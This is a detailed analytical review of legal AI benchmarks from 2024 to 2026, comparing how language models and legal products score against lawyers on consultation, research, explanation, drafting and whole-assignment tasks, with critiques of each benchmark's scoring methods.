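The difference between examinations and consultations almost disappears among the hardest questions. On the 117 questions where no model reached 75%, Chen and colleagues found that ten models did better on examinations and eight on consultations, and the five best models all did better on consultations. But selecting only hard questions removes most of the difference in difficulty in the full test. The published averages imply that only about 14 of the 117 are examination questions, which is 8% of all the examination questions, compared with 22% of the consultations. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest score on the hard examination questions, but about 14 questions are too few to reveal much about the model.

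Systems scored highest on average on consultation tasks in PLawBench, but consultation was the weaker of the two task families in LexRubric. Both results can hold because the benchmarks compared consultation with different kinds of task and used the word differently. PLawBench mostly rewards establishing what the client has left out, while LexRubric mostly rewards a correct and useful answer. SG-LegalClarify, which tested 19 models on Singapore law, covers both applying the law and recognising when a question is ambiguous (Sehwag, 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*).

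GPT-5.2's results show how much the definition of a task can matter. It had the highest consultation score of 24 models in PLawBench, at 80%, but scored only 57% on consultation in LexRubric, where it ranked 14th of 18 overall. This may be because it is good at asking questions but poor at stating Chinese law. Its LexRubric score for legal accuracy, 38%, was by far the lowest among the 14 stronger models. However, it had the second-highest score for citing statutes in PLawBench, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

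### Comparisons with lawyers

Neither Chinese benchmark reports how lawyers score on the same questions. The first Vals Legal AI Report, published in February 2025 by the evaluation company Vals AI, did include a group of lawyers. According to Legal Tech Monitor, a legal technology news site, the study used more than 500 samples of work from large US law firms to test four commercial AI products on seven tasks. The lawyers received the work as ordinary client requests and did not know they were part of a study.

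The products did best at answering questions about a document they were given, with Harvey scoring highest at 94.8%. Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel had the best score for summarising documents, 77.2%, and every product beat the lawyers at that task. On chronologies, which put the events of a case in order, Harvey and the lawyers both scored 80.2%.

The lawyers did better than every product at redlining (marking proposed changes in a contract). They scored 79.7%, almost the same as on chronologies, so redlining was apparently no harder for them and not graded much more strictly. The products' weakness in redlining is therefore better evidence that their performance really differs by type of task than a low score alone would be.

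The lawyers also scored higher than AI on research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings, by 70.1% to 55.2%. Their own score was fairly low, which suggests the task was hard for everyone. Only one AI product, Vecflow's Oliver, attempted it, so the AI score may reflect Oliver's particular abilities as much as the difficulty of the task.

Vendors could choose which tasks to enter, so the best scores on different tasks often belong to different products. After the report was written, LexisNexis withdrew its results for every task except legal research, which Vals AI left for a separate study. Comparing tasks within one product avoids some of this problem. CoCounsel scored from 73.2% to 89.6% across four tasks, and vLex's Vincent AI from 53.6% to 72.7% across six. Vincent AI sometimes declined to answer when it had too little information. The report praised these refusals, but they lowered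 the product's scores. Some of the gap between products may therefore come from scoring refusals no better than wrong answers.

Whether lawyers or AI systems do better can also change quickly. Vals AI's *VLAIR* describes a follow-up that compared lawyers with three legal AI products and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions. By October 2025 the AI products were more accurate than the lawyers, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), though the three biggest AI legal research platforms did not take part.

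*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) reports a much smaller comparison. Five models from early 2024 and one junior lawyer worked on the same dispute, about a restaurant customer who found an insect in her drink. Each had to summarise the case, draft a complaint, advise the client, find at least five relevant precedents and write a judgment. Law students then rated the results from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness, without knowing that one of the six participants was human.

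| Task | Highest rated | The lawyer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Claude 3 | lowest |
| Complaint | Claude 3 | close behind |
| Advice | GPT-4 | lowest |
| Precedents | the lawyer | highest |
| Judgment | Claude 3 | below the leading models |

The models' clear weakness was in supplying precedents. A manual check found that every case they supplied was either invented or irrelevant to the dispute, including those from Gemini, which had internet access.

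The other results are less secure. Each family had one task, with one output from each participant, so the comparison covers only 30 texts. A different complaint, or a second attempt at the same one, might have changed the ranking. Adding raters gives a better estimate of what students think of those 30 texts, but no information about other tasks. The number of raters is also unclear. Hemrajani reports 50, but his results equate 18 raters with 55%, which implies 33.

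The lawyer's work is also a doubtful measure of how difficult each task is. Students criticised the lawyer's summary for being too brief, and Hemrajani suggests that the longer AI answers had raised their expectations. If students reward length, they will rate the models' summaries and advice more highly than a busy client would. Length did not help the models on precedents, because the students noticed that cases were fake.

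### Explaining the law and finding local help

A much newer test, with results published in November 2026 by Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures, assessed 23 models as a first point of contact for people with civil legal problems. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that the models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts, but only 30% to 50% of the criteria for identifying a specific service, such as a local legal-aid group or a court's self-help centre.

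The lowest score for explaining the law was at least 28 points higher than the highest score for referrals. All 23 models therefore did better at explaining the law than at referrals, so the gap can't come from a few poor models.

The test used 252 scenarios set in six US states, with another 252 kept private for checking the results. GPT-5 played the person seeking help. The models could ask it questions and search the web, so a lack of access to current information does not by itself explain the low scores. The models often named national directories, which appeared in at least 70% of the final responses from 21 systems. Vals AI's experts warned that users might still have to work out which listed service covers their area.

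Even here, the scoring leaves some doubt, because the criteria for referrals may be harder to satisfy than those for explanations. An explanation can be partly right, while a referral has to name a suitable organisation in the right place. That strictness is still reasonable, because a legal-aid office can't help someone whose county it doesn't serve.

The overall scores don't show this contrast. Vals AI set 80% as the threshold for a dependable first contact, and a model can come within four points of it while failing at least half of the referral criteria. No system reached the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came first with 76.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 74.9% and Meta's Wonder Full with 74.7%, but the differences between them were within the margin of error.

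### What a single legal average conceals

LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks released in 2023, was an early attempt to test many kinds of legal work together. Legal experts contributed tasks in six categories: spotting issues, recalling rules, applying rules, predicting outcomes, interpreting texts and recognising what a part of an argument does. Most of the tasks have short answers that software can check.

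The scores are now high and close together. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* put Claude Fable 5 first in October 2026 with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The first and fiftieth models are less than 5 percentage points apart. Qwen 3.8 Max, which led the test of first legal help, is 51st with 83.6%, a low rank that mostly reflects how close the scores are.

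Two models can score similarly on LegalBench and very differently on another legal test. GPT-5 scored 86.0% on LegalBench, about 6 points above the 80.1% scored by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but the two models are 51 points apart on drafting in PLawBench. The tests differ in language, legal system and scoring, so the figures don't isolate the effect of drafting. They do show that a general legal score is a poor guide to how much better a new model will be at a particular job.

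Scores also fall when the same company's tests require longer answers. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench Leaderboard and Methodology* reports results on 262 expert-written questions about US immigration law. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 75.4%, 13 points below its LegalBench score, and Wonder Full scores 16 points lower than it does on LegalBench. The two models come from different companies and drop by similar amounts, which suggests that most of the change comes from harder questions or stricter scoring rather than from either model's particular weaknesses.

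### Which orderings recur

| Test | Systems | Average by family | Mean across families | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLawBench | 24 models | drafting 51.4, analysis 60.5, consultation 62.5 | 58.1 | 11 |
| LexRubric | 18 models | consultation 52.6, examination 59.0 | 55.8 | 6 |
| First Vals report | CoCounsel | four tasks, from 73.2 to 89.6 | 79.5 | 16 |
| First Vals report | Vincent AI | six tasks, from 53.6 to 72.7 | not given | 19 |
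| First legal help, 2026 | 23 models | referrals 30–50, explanations 78–87 | not given | at least 28 for each model |

The ranges are not a ranking of how uneven the systems are, because a test with six families will usually have a wider range than a test with two, and averages near the top or bottom of the scale leave less room for differences. Hemrajani's ratings are missing because he published most of them only as charts.

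In several of these tests, models do well when they explain general law or work from material they are given, and worse when they have to identify the specific authority or organisation that fits the case. They were weak on statutes in PLawBench, precedents in the Indian study and local services in the 2026 test. The research on company filings fits the pattern too, though only one product attempted it. The pattern appears in three countries, with different graders and with models from 2024 to 2026, so a quirk of one rubric is unlikely to explain it. But it describes differences between a model's own scores, and the October 2025 research test showed that it does not imply models will be worse than people at finding authorities.

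Drafting ranked differently in the two studies. It was among the models' better tasks in the Indian study, where Claude 3 matched the lawyer, but it was usually their worst in PLawBench. The assignments had little in common. Hemrajani gave the models clear facts and a template for the complaint, while Shi and colleagues gave them a confused client whose demands were sometimes unreasonable. "Drafting" can mean filling in a known form or deciding what the document should ask for, and these results give no reason to expect a model to score the same on both.

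The ranking of different types of task can also change as models improve. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, PLawBench scores rose by 51 points for drafting, 31 for consultation and 21 for case analysis, which moved drafting from the weakest of the three to second. A law firm that decided in 2024 which tasks to keep away from AI would have needed to test them again a year later.

### Evidence from outside law

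Tests of other kinds of work also find that models do better at some tasks than others, but they don't establish the same ordering of tasks. The test most like the legal-help one is NextLadder Ventures' *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026), another joint evaluation with Vals AI, this time of general-purpose models. As its title indicates, the main problem was again that the advice left out important details.

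The nine agent benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analyzed cover a wider range of work. Spreading the tasks over all nine made the ranking of models more reliable. That would not have happened if models differed only in general ability and some benchmarks were harder for all of them, so models must have had different strengths on different benchmarks. Some of those strengths may come from the scaffolds rather than the models, because the benchmarks did not all use the same scaffolds.

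It is less clear whether better models perform more evenly. Mathur and colleagues found stronger models more uneven across scientific questions, but PLawBench suggests the opposite. Among the 12 models with the highest overall scores, the average gap between a model's best and worst task family was 12 points, compared with 17 among the other 12, or about 16 without Ernie. Both results can be true, because the scientific study compared questions within one kind of task, while PLawBench compared whole families. A model could become more even across families and still vary widely between questions.

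## Tests of explaining the law and finding precedents

A benchmark that covers several kinds of legal work has to score them all in a similar way, but a study of one kind can choose a method that suits it. A list of required points is not always suitable for scoring explanations, because two good answers to an unsettled question can reach opposite conclusions. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, therefore asked experts which of two answers they would rather give a student.

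### Explanations judged by law professors

Sixteen contract law professors from 14 US law schools, all teaching from the same casebook, each submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class. The researchers chose 40, ten in each of four categories: what a particular case or statute says, what a doctrine means, how the law applies to invented facts, and why a rule exists. One question is whether a counteroffer ends the original offer. Another is whether someone who has promised $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race can withdraw the offer when the swimmers are halfway through.

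Each professor then answered about ten questions from colleagues, with instructions to write for no more than three minutes and to avoid research if possible. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook. Their prompts asked for 50 to 108 words, the typical length of a professor's answer. Finally, the professors judged 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers, but no professor judged their own. They had to pick one answer from each pair and could flag either as harmful to a student's learning.

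The professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's in 75% of comparisons. The category made little difference. Gemini won 74% of comparisons on invented facts and 77% on cases and statutes, and NotebookLM won 73% and 77%, with the other categories in between. A win rate only measures the systems against the professors, so it does not show that they explained everything equally well. If both sides find it harder to apply the law to new facts than to recall it, both will give worse answers and the win rate will not change.

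Results varied far more between professors than between categories. The best professor won 51% of comparisons with the AI systems, and the weakest won 3%. As judges, all 16 professors preferred the AI answers overall, and even the one who preferred them least often did so in 56% of comparisons. The AI systems were therefore about as good as the best professor and much better than the average one. The range from 3% to 51% describes differences between people, so it doesn't show that any one professor was inconsistent. The study also can't show whether Gemini would have done as well with a second set of answers.

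On average, judges flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful, compared with 12% of the professors' answers. Individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%. Without the professor with the highest rate, the average for the other 15 would still be about 10%. These rates are averages of the share of judges who flagged each answer, so the 3.5% could come from many answers that an occasional judge flagged or, more worryingly for students, from a few that most judges flagged.

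Judges also disagreed with each other. When two professors compared the same two answers, one from Gemini and one from a colleague, they made the same choice about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on doctrine and invented facts. Salinas and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared professional standard, because it exceeds the lowest agreement that the win rates allow. That minimum is easy to exceed, since two judges who each picked Gemini 76% of the time, regardless of the answers, would agree 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). Only the policy figure is well above that. On doctrine and invented facts, the professors agreed that the AI's answers were usually better but hardly agreed on the exceptions.

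The result may not extend far beyond these 40 questions. First-year contract law is standard material, and the researchers avoided niche topics. The professors who wrote the questions labelled 24 of them as having a clear answer and only two as resting on a false premise. A model that tends to agree with its user might do worse on that last kind of question. The professors also had only three minutes and no library. They might have beaten the AI with an hour, but a student who asks a professor a question in passing doesn't get an hour of the professor's time.

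Preferring an answer doesn't show that it is accurate either, since an answer can win because it is fuller or because the alternative is worse. Longer answers won more often, although length and six other features of the writing didn't fully explain the AI's advantage. The harm flags give some protection against fluent but false answers, since contracts professors should notice a serious mistake about contracts. They would be less likely to notice a wrong date or a misquoted section number, which they weren't instructed to look up.

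The professors judged the answers in August 2025. To rank other systems, including newer ones, Salinas and colleagues used an automated judge, Llama 4 Maverick, which agreed with the majority of professors about as often as the most representative professor did. The judge ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and every AI system above the professors' average. It ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at explaining the law.

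### Guidance on a person's own case

Unlike contracts students, who ask about general rules, people with a legal problem need to know how the rules apply to them. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026) covers seven types of user, including employers and university advisers. Claude Fable 5.1, the leading model in October 2026, met 75% of the criteria on average but answered only 26% of the questions fully correctly. For the most vulnerable users, such as people with temporary protection from deportation, the best model met only 64% of the criteria.

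All 25 models were better at explaining general immigration rules than at applying them to the user's situation. Some models asked the user more questions, which earned credit for fact-finding but did not improve their legal guidance. The criteria for applying the rules may be harder to meet, but the result is consistent with the legal-help test that EconoTimes reported, in which models explained the law well but struggled to name a local service.

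The age of the rule made a much bigger difference. The models met 64% of the criteria on established law and 7% of those on policies from 2025 and 2026. Together, the 25 models met only 29% of the criteria on recent policy, counting a criterion as met if any model met it. If each had met a random 7%, they would together have met about 85% (1 − 0.927²⁵), so the models must largely fail on the same criteria. Asking a second model about a new rule is therefore unlikely to help, but a user who knows about this weakness can look up new rules and rely on the model mainly for old ones.

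Web search narrows the gap but does not close it. The best model with search met 43% of the criteria on recent rules. Search helped employers most, raising the overall score on their questions by about 10 points. Without search, no model identified a March 2026 change in how the US immigration enforcement agency treats errors in the forms employers use to verify a worker's right to work.

Models can also have trouble recalling settled law outside the United States. Legal professionals wrote the 1,100 questions in SG-LegalClarify, the Singapore benchmark that Sehwag describes. Models with web search met 63% of the mandatory criteria overall, but only 56.5% of those for identifying the right legal rule. A model may know the general principles of English common law but miss where Singapore's statutes depart from them. Models are good at explaining law that many people have written about and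 that has not changed lately, but they are less reliable on other law.

Many of the Singapore questions also omitted facts that the answer depended on, such as a speeding driver's type of vehicle. Without web search, models asked no clarifying question in about 39% of these cases. Even when models had search and asked about every missing fact, they reached the correct conclusion only 56% of the time. They reached a wrong conclusion 32% of the time and gave none in the remaining cases.

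### Early tests of case law

Research on precedents began with simpler tests of what models knew about real cases. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Matthew Dahl and colleagues, tested models on randomly chosen US federal cases without giving them a search tool. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. Models did better on Supreme Court cases than on those of the lowest federal courts, and better at naming a judge than at stating what the court had decided. Most did no better than guessing when asked whether one decision agreed with another, a serious weakness for anyone who needs to know whether a precedent still stands.

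In *Hallucination-Free?*, Varun Magesh and colleagues then tested commercial research products that search a legal database before answering. They counted an answer as a failure if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support its claim, even if the claim was true. The products failed on 17% to 33% of queries, according to the review of earlier work in *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Searching a database of real cases made invented ones less likely, but a lawyer still had to read the case to check whether it said what the product claimed.

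Both studies tested systems that developers have since replaced, so the error rates they found no longer apply to the tools a lawyer would use. Newer research agents can search many times and read full opinions before they answer.

### AI products against lawyers in 2025

The October 2025 study by Vals AI compared Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT with lawyers from a US firm. The lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI, and had two weeks to answer 200 questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, authoritativeness (the relevance and validity of the cited sources) for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

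The four products averaged between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers averaged 69%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialised products, at 80%, but the specialised products scored 6 points higher on average for authoritativeness. Knowing the answer and finding the right source for it are evidently different abilities. This difference appeared even though the study made finding sources easier: each question specified where to look, for example in California primary law, so participants didn't have to work out which state's law applied.

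On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores averaged 14 points lower than on the rest. The lawyers' scores fell too, so these questions were harder for people as well as for AI. Only ChatGPT's average didn't change, but 14 questions are too few to show that it had any special ability here.

The averages hide large differences on individual questions. One question asked whether California law lets a buyer cancel a purchase if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised this as a question about securities and scored 100%. Some AI products took it to be about real estate, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%. On another question, about the Federal Trade Commission's power over nonprofits, the products scored between 80% and 100%, while the lawyers scored 18% because their short answer left out the exceptions.

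According to Vals AI, the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points. When the lawyers won, they won by an average of only 9. These margins don't fit the overall scores. With 150 wins by 31 points and about 50 losses by 9, the AI products would have led by 21 points on average, but their published lead is between 5 and 9. Vals AI may have calculated the 31 points by comparing the lawyers with the best product on each question. It doesn't explain the calculation, so the margins are better evidence that the contests were lopsided than of the size of the gap.

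The lawyers also had fewer scores of zero than the AI products. Their answers were more often right but incomplete, and earned partial credit. A product can have a higher average than a lawyer despite having more zeros. For example, a product that scores 95% on 16 questions and zero on four averages 76%, more than a lawyer who scores 69% on all 20. The product is the better choice if someone will check the answers, but possibly the worse one if nobody will.

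Averaging the four products can explain why the lawyers' margins were narrow even though AI received more zeros. If one product scores zero and the other three score 90%, the four average 67.5%, only 1.5 points below the lawyers' 69%. The comparison doesn't show the failure, but a firm that bought the failing product would still have no usable answer. The products must often have failed on different questions, or the lawyers' margins would have been larger.

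Some failures were easy to notice. Counsel Stack and Midpage returned nothing on seven occasions because of technical faults. On another 18, Alexi, Midpage or ChatGPT responded that it could not find the necessary documents, although ChatGPT sometimes answered from memory anyway and earned partial credit. A lawyer who receives no answer knows to do the research herself. Confident wrong answers are more dangerous, but Vals AI did not publish how many of the zero scores came from them.

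### Precedent search by 2026 models

Vals AI's newer test is much stricter. Drozdov and colleagues, who work at the company, had 15 practising attorneys write 413 research questions, spending about four hours on each. In one question, a Virginia haulage company leases refrigerated trailers from a finance company. The trailers break down, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the haulage company wants to stop paying. One model's published answer relied on the right Virginia statutes, but the only court decision it cited was from Iowa. A Virginia court may find an Iowa decision persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

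The models worked as agents that could search the web and a database of court opinions, open documents and look up passages in them. An answer passed only if it met every criterion, including citing the required authorities, and its links led to the sources it named. Of 13 models released between February and June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 43% of the questions, although it earned 85% of the available points with partial credit.

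Most of the failures were substantial. Across all models, answers missed a criterion of the highest importance, such as the central legal conclusion, on 29.5% of questions. Others lacked a particular statute or controlling case. Another 4.3% met every criterion and failed only because a link was invalid or led to something else.

Claude Opus 4.8's errors seem to have been concentrated in certain questions rather than scattered evenly. The typical rubric had nine criteria. If the model had an independent 85% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all nine in about 24% of its answers. It actually met every criterion in 43% of them.

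Questions that required the models to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting decisions or the laws of two states, were among the hardest. The models passed 20% of them, compared with 30% of the others, and every model did worse on them. These questions had slightly fewer grading criteria than the others, so longer rubrics don't explain the gap. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were about average in difficulty. The models apparently had more trouble weighing one authority against another than checking whether a single authority was still valid.

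Newer models have raised the best score. In November, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first, with 55.8% on the 208 questions used for its public ranking. Three other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, scored 55.3%, one question fewer. A company's newer models do not always score higher than its older ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, but the later GPT-6.1 Sol scored 38%.

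The area of law mattered at least as much as the choice among good models. On average, the 91 models in the ranking passed 49% of health law questions and 16% of family law questions. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 80% of the health questions and 14% of the family questions, while Gemini 4 Carbon passed 70% and 45%. Both models answered the same family questions, so at least part of the difference between them must come from the models or from chance. Chance is possible because there were only 22 family questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon passed just seven more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

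These pass rates also depend on the graders. Before the main test, three attorneys marked a sample of answers criterion by criterion, and on average they agreed with each other on 83% of the criteria. The automated judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with the attorneys' majority on 87% of the criteria and with their overall verdict on 87% of the answers. It was sometimes stricter than the attorneys and sometimes more lenient, so its errors affect confidence in a particular verdict more than they affect the average pass rate.

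### What each design can show

| Test | Comparison | What the score measures | Leading or typical AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts explanations | professors with three minutes | share of comparisons won | 75% |
| Immigration Bench | expert criteria | criteria met; fully correct answers | 75%; 26% |
| Vals research study, 2025 | lawyers with two weeks | partial credit | 74–78%, lawyers 69% |
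| Legal Research Bench | expert criteria | fully correct answers with valid sources | 56% |

The first and last rows don't show that AI explains the law better than it finds precedents, because the two tests use different standards. An answer in the first only has to be better than a professor's quick reply, while an answer in the last has to be complete. If lawyers compared the research answers with a colleague's in the same way, they might prefer the AI's most of the time. Salinas and colleagues similarly attribute the conclusions of earlier studies that were less favourable to AI to differences in the tasks and the evaluation.

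The research benchmark also has no scores for lawyers working under the same rules. A pass rate of 56% is too low for anyone to rely on the answers unchecked, but it doesn't show that the models are worse than a junior lawyer, who might also miss one of several required authorities. Conversely, the contracts study doesn't show how many of the winning explanations were fully correct.

Changing the tools gives better evidence of a difference between the two families. Drozdov and colleagues ran the same models without tools, in a single attempt, and Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 43% to 9%. Part of that fall may be because answers had to include working links, which are hard to produce from memory. Its partial-credit score fell less, from 85% to 63%, so it could recall much of the law but rarely everything a complete answer needed.

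In the contracts study, access to a source brought no such benefit. NotebookLM won only 40% of its comparisons with plain Gemini, and only 42% where the casebook contained the answer. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini's training already covered first-year contract law and that long extracts from the book may have distracted NotebookLM. The two studies suggest that a model can explain familiar doctrine without a source but has to look up the authorities for a particular case. The quality of its research depends partly on the search tools and the database, which a buyer can test separately from the model.

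None of these results shows whether a model would succeed on the same questions again. Vals AI submitted each question at least three times in its 2025 study, but published no comparison of the attempts. Drozdov and colleagues ran each question only once, so a consistent model and an erratic one could have received the same pass rate.

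## Tests of drafting and complete legal assignments

A grader can check a precedent search by reading the cases it cites. A draft is harder to check because no single text is the right answer. In the non-compete dispute, one good lawyer might send the company a firm letter denying any breach, and another might send a friendly letter offering to return documents. Either could serve the client. A grader has to accept many different versions but still catch a false concession that would ruin any of them.

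Competent graders can also disagree about what a draft is for. Stanford Law School's recorded discussion *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* notes that nobody can say whether a model drafted a good contract without first deciding how the contract should shift risk. A clause can be legally correct but useless to the business that asked for it.

### Contract drafts by lawyers and AI tools

In September 2025, LegalBenchmarks.ai, a community project of legal and AI professionals, published a comparison of 13 AI tools with in-house commercial lawyers who averaged ten years' experience. Practising attorneys contributed the 30 tasks, which ranged from basic clauses to complex commercial arrangements. The tools and lawyers produced 450 drafts in total.

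HumanSignal, which supplied the grading software, describes the grading in *How Legalbenchmarks.ai Built a Domain-Specific AI Benchmark*. A draft counted as reliable only if it followed the instructions, got every material fact right and applied the correct legal principles. Two automated judges assessed each draft. Legal experts decided the cases where the judges disagreed and spot-checked other results.

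On 30 drafting tasks, the lawyers produced reliable drafts 56.7% of the time, according to LawSites, a legal technology news site. The AI tools averaged 57% and ranged from 44% to 73.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, narrowly ahead of GPT-5 and one draft ahead of the best lawyer, who scored 70%.

The 29-point gap between the best and worst tools is also weak evidence that some are better than others. If all 13 had an independent 57% chance of success on every task, luck alone would produce a gap of about 30 points on average. This calculation overstates the effect of luck if some tasks were easy for every tool and others hard for every tool, but the study gives little reason to think that Gemini would come first again on 30 new contracts.

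Lawyers did better than AI on tasks that required commercial judgment or combining several sources of information. They were better at working out what the client wanted and at avoiding unnecessary concessions to the other side. In one task, the drafter had to combine a template, a term sheet and emails, and some of the company details appeared only in a screenshot. The human draft included all of those details, while every AI draft left some out or got some wrong.

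The tools did better than the lawyers on routine accuracy. When asked for a 10% penalty clause, every tool wrote 10%, while one lawyer wrote 9%. In the high-risk tasks, 83% of drafts from specialised legal tools and 55% of those from general tools explicitly warned of legal risks, but none of the lawyers' drafts did. One of these tasks asked for a penalty that was possibly unenforceable under New York law, so a client who received the lawyer's clause without a warning might have relied on it.

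Each draft also received a usefulness score out of 9, based on its helpfulness, clarity and length. The lawyers averaged 7.53, and both the legal and the general tools averaged about 7.25. The lawyers' drafts were reliable about as often as the average tool's and were slightly more useful. LegalBenchmarks.ai tested only junior to mid-level drafting, so the results provide little evidence about complicated negotiations.

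### Complete assignments

A clause is usually only part of what a law firm delivers. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) introduced a test of whole assignments in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*. All three work at Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms. The Legal Agent Benchmark has 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 grading criteria, or about 60 per task. Each task gives an agent a folder of documents and a short instruction, like one from a partner to a junior lawyer.

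In one task, the fictional company Crestview Software Solutions is for sale at $458 million. The agent has to find every contract that a change of ownership would affect, assess the risk to the deal and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The folder contains eight important contracts and other documents that may be irrelevant. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal problems. For each problem, it checks whether the memo gives the underlying facts, the severity, the financial exposure and a recommended action.

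Grupen and colleagues chose all-pass scoring. They argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes. This is a good argument if the report goes straight to the board, but it is weaker when lawyers delegate work to agents and review the result, as the same article recommends. A reviewer who receives eight of the ten risks still has to search for the others, but she may finish sooner than if she had started from nothing.

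Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra's *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026) reported the first results three weeks later. On a private set of similar tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest all-pass score, 7.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.2%, GPT-5.5 scored 2.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.8%.

Agents that checked a draft and then revised it scored 1.5 points higher on average than those that didn't. That is a large difference when the best score is 7.1%, but revising may not have caused it. Opus 4.7 revised its work unusually often and also had the highest score, so some of the difference may come from that model's other strengths.

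### Could the change of leader be chance?

Grupen and colleagues divided the practice areas into three groups with equal numbers of tasks, and a different model came first in each. GPT-5.5 led on work for regulated and emerging companies, Opus 4.7 on corporate transactions and funds, and Sonnet 4.6 on privacy, tax and private clients. The researchers concluded that no single model is best for all legal work and that the strongest systems would use several.

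The published percentages are consistent with a set of 120 tasks, the size of Harvey's private set in later tests. If the test used 120 tasks, Opus 4.7 passed the equivalent of 8.5, Sonnet 4.6 6.5 and GPT-5.5 2.5. Half-tasks are possible because the scores are averages of several gradings. GPT-5.5 therefore led its group of 40 tasks by at most 2.5 tasks. Its lead would be that large only if all its successes were in that group and the other models had none there.

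If each model's chance of success in every group equaled its overall pass rate, Sonnet 4.6 would still lead at least one group more than half the time, because it passed only two fewer tasks than Opus 4.7 overall. GPT-5.5 would lead a group outright about one time in ten. GPT-5.5's lead is therefore only weak evidence of a real strength, especially since the 24 practice areas could be grouped in many other ways, which might have produced different leaders.

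Harvey also had a commercial reason to favor the article's conclusion, because it was already selling the kind of system the article recommends. For years it sent customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*. Harvey has since launched its own model, Tenet. The advice to use several models may be right, but a lead of at most 2.5 tasks is too small to establish that.

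Newer results show the same pattern with smaller margins. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) breaks down results on Harvey's private tasks by practice area. Among the five models that met the most criteria overall, a different one led in each of five areas: intellectual property, mergers, data privacy, energy and real estate. Each area has five tasks with about 60 criteria per task, or roughly 300 criteria in total. The leads range from 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, which is less than one criterion to about four. A firm that chose a different model for each area on this basis would mostly be responding to chance differences.

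Differences between the areas are larger, but they are also based on few tasks. Averaged over all 44 models, the pass rate was highest in energy and natural resources, at 30.5%. If every model passed one of the five energy tasks, that task would contribute 20 of the 30.5 percentage points.

### What changed by November 2026

By 19 November the best score had risen to 27.08%, scored by Gemini 4 Argon. Two Meta models, Muse Ember and Muse Spark Open, each scored 25%. Gemini's lead over them was 2.5 tasks, again too small to show which was better.

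The rise from 7.1% reflects changes in how the models were tested as well as progress in the models. Harvey had since removed 17 criteria that were impossible to meet. If they were present in May, they made as many as 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass. Vals AI also improved the scaffold and fixed a fault that had hidden tracked changes from the judges, who could not see which words an agent had inserted or deleted.

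Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria. If its failures were independent, it would complete only about 10% of tasks with 60 criteria, so they must be concentrated in some of the tasks, as Claude Opus 4.8's were in legal research. GPT-6.2 Astra met almost as many criteria (94.6%) but completed only 16.25% of the tasks.

A rubric can also miss false statements, because it mostly lists what a document should contain. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses Harvey's 120 private tasks but gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, meaning a statement that the source documents don't support and that would mislead a reader on an important point. The highest score is 20.8%, achieved by Astra for Law 6.2, an OpenAI model with access to a legal search index. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96% of the criteria, more than Astra for Law, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations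 per task and scored only 8.9%.

The table below compares nine models that appear in both tests. The first score comes from Vals AI, and the other two columns from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | All-pass score | Score with hallucination check | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder | 23.75% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Wonder Full | 23.33% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.25% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
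| Grok 4.7 | 18.33% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.25% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.08% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.08% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.25% | 6.9% | 0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.00% | 7.2% | 0.75 |
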